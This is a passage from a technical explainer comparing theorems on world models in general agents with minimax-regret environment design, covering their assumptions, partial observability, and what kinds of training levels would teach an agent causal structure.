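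The condition is strict, since one goal on which the agent always fails makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested agents that violate it in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agent failed completely on some goals, but they could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other assumptions by extending the result to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part.

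### How far regret training meets these conditions

Both theorems assume an agent that already has low regret and don't cover how to train one. The comparison with UED below is therefore an inference from their assumptions, and neither paper proves it.

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues | Minimax regret training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Every variable in the environment | The goal | The levels in one level space, usually with one goal |
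| Condition on the agent | Within δ of the best under every mixture of interventions | At least 1 − δ times the best success rate on every goal up to depth n | Smallest achievable worst-case regret, at equilibrium |
| What the agent is told | Which mixture is in force | The goal and the full state | Its observations, often only part of the level |
| Which regret counts | True regret | True regret | Estimated regret, in most training runs |

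Regret training comes closest to the first theorem, because both concern the worst case over a set of changes, and a teacher that sets the position of the cheese carries out a local intervention. But the teacher changes only the features in the level space, while the theorem requires low regret under changes to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model. If the friction of the floor is the same in every level, a student can have zero regret on every level without knowing how friction affects it.

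The students that learned to follow a wall show that an agent can reach low regret in one level space with a simple rule that needs no map of the maze. This rule would fail if the goal were in an open area away from the walls, or if the task were to visit two rooms in a certain order.

When the student can't see part of the level, minimax regret doesn't achieve the low regret under every mixture that the first theorem requires. In the earlier choice between an apple worth 3 and a banana worth 10, an agent that satisfies the theorem with a small δ knows the odds and acts on them, so it changes from bananas to apples when apples are correct about 77% of the time. The minimax regret policy eats the apple 23% of the time whatever the odds, so it earns an average of 0.69 instead of 3 if the apple is always correct. A student that sees the whole level avoids this loss, but it also doesn't need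 to learn any odds.

The second theorem requires many goals, and most UED students have only one. Students trained with ATLAS come closer to meeting this condition because they follow instructions with up to five steps, but their tasks don't include choices that depend on how often an action succeeds. The theorem also covers only one environment at a time. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false for a collection of mazes because no action turns one maze into another, though the theorem could apply within each maze. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. So more goals alone would not make up for a level space that is too narrow.

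The theorems assume low regret in every case, which trained students don't achieve. In JaxNav, the best students still failed almost every time on 28 of 10,000 solvable levels, so their worst-case regret was close to 1, which makes a worst-case bound useless. The experiment with 20 states suggests that low average regret may be enough to recover a good model, but it varied the goals in one small environment. Nobody has shown the same for a student trained by a regret teacher on many levels.

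If these results carry over, the number of levels matters less than the choices the student has to make in them. A student can't learn about ice from a billion mazes without it, but a few levels with a short icy route and a long dry one make its return depend on how slippery ice is. A regret teacher can find such levels once ice is in the level space, because a student that misjudges the ice takes the wrong route and has high regret.
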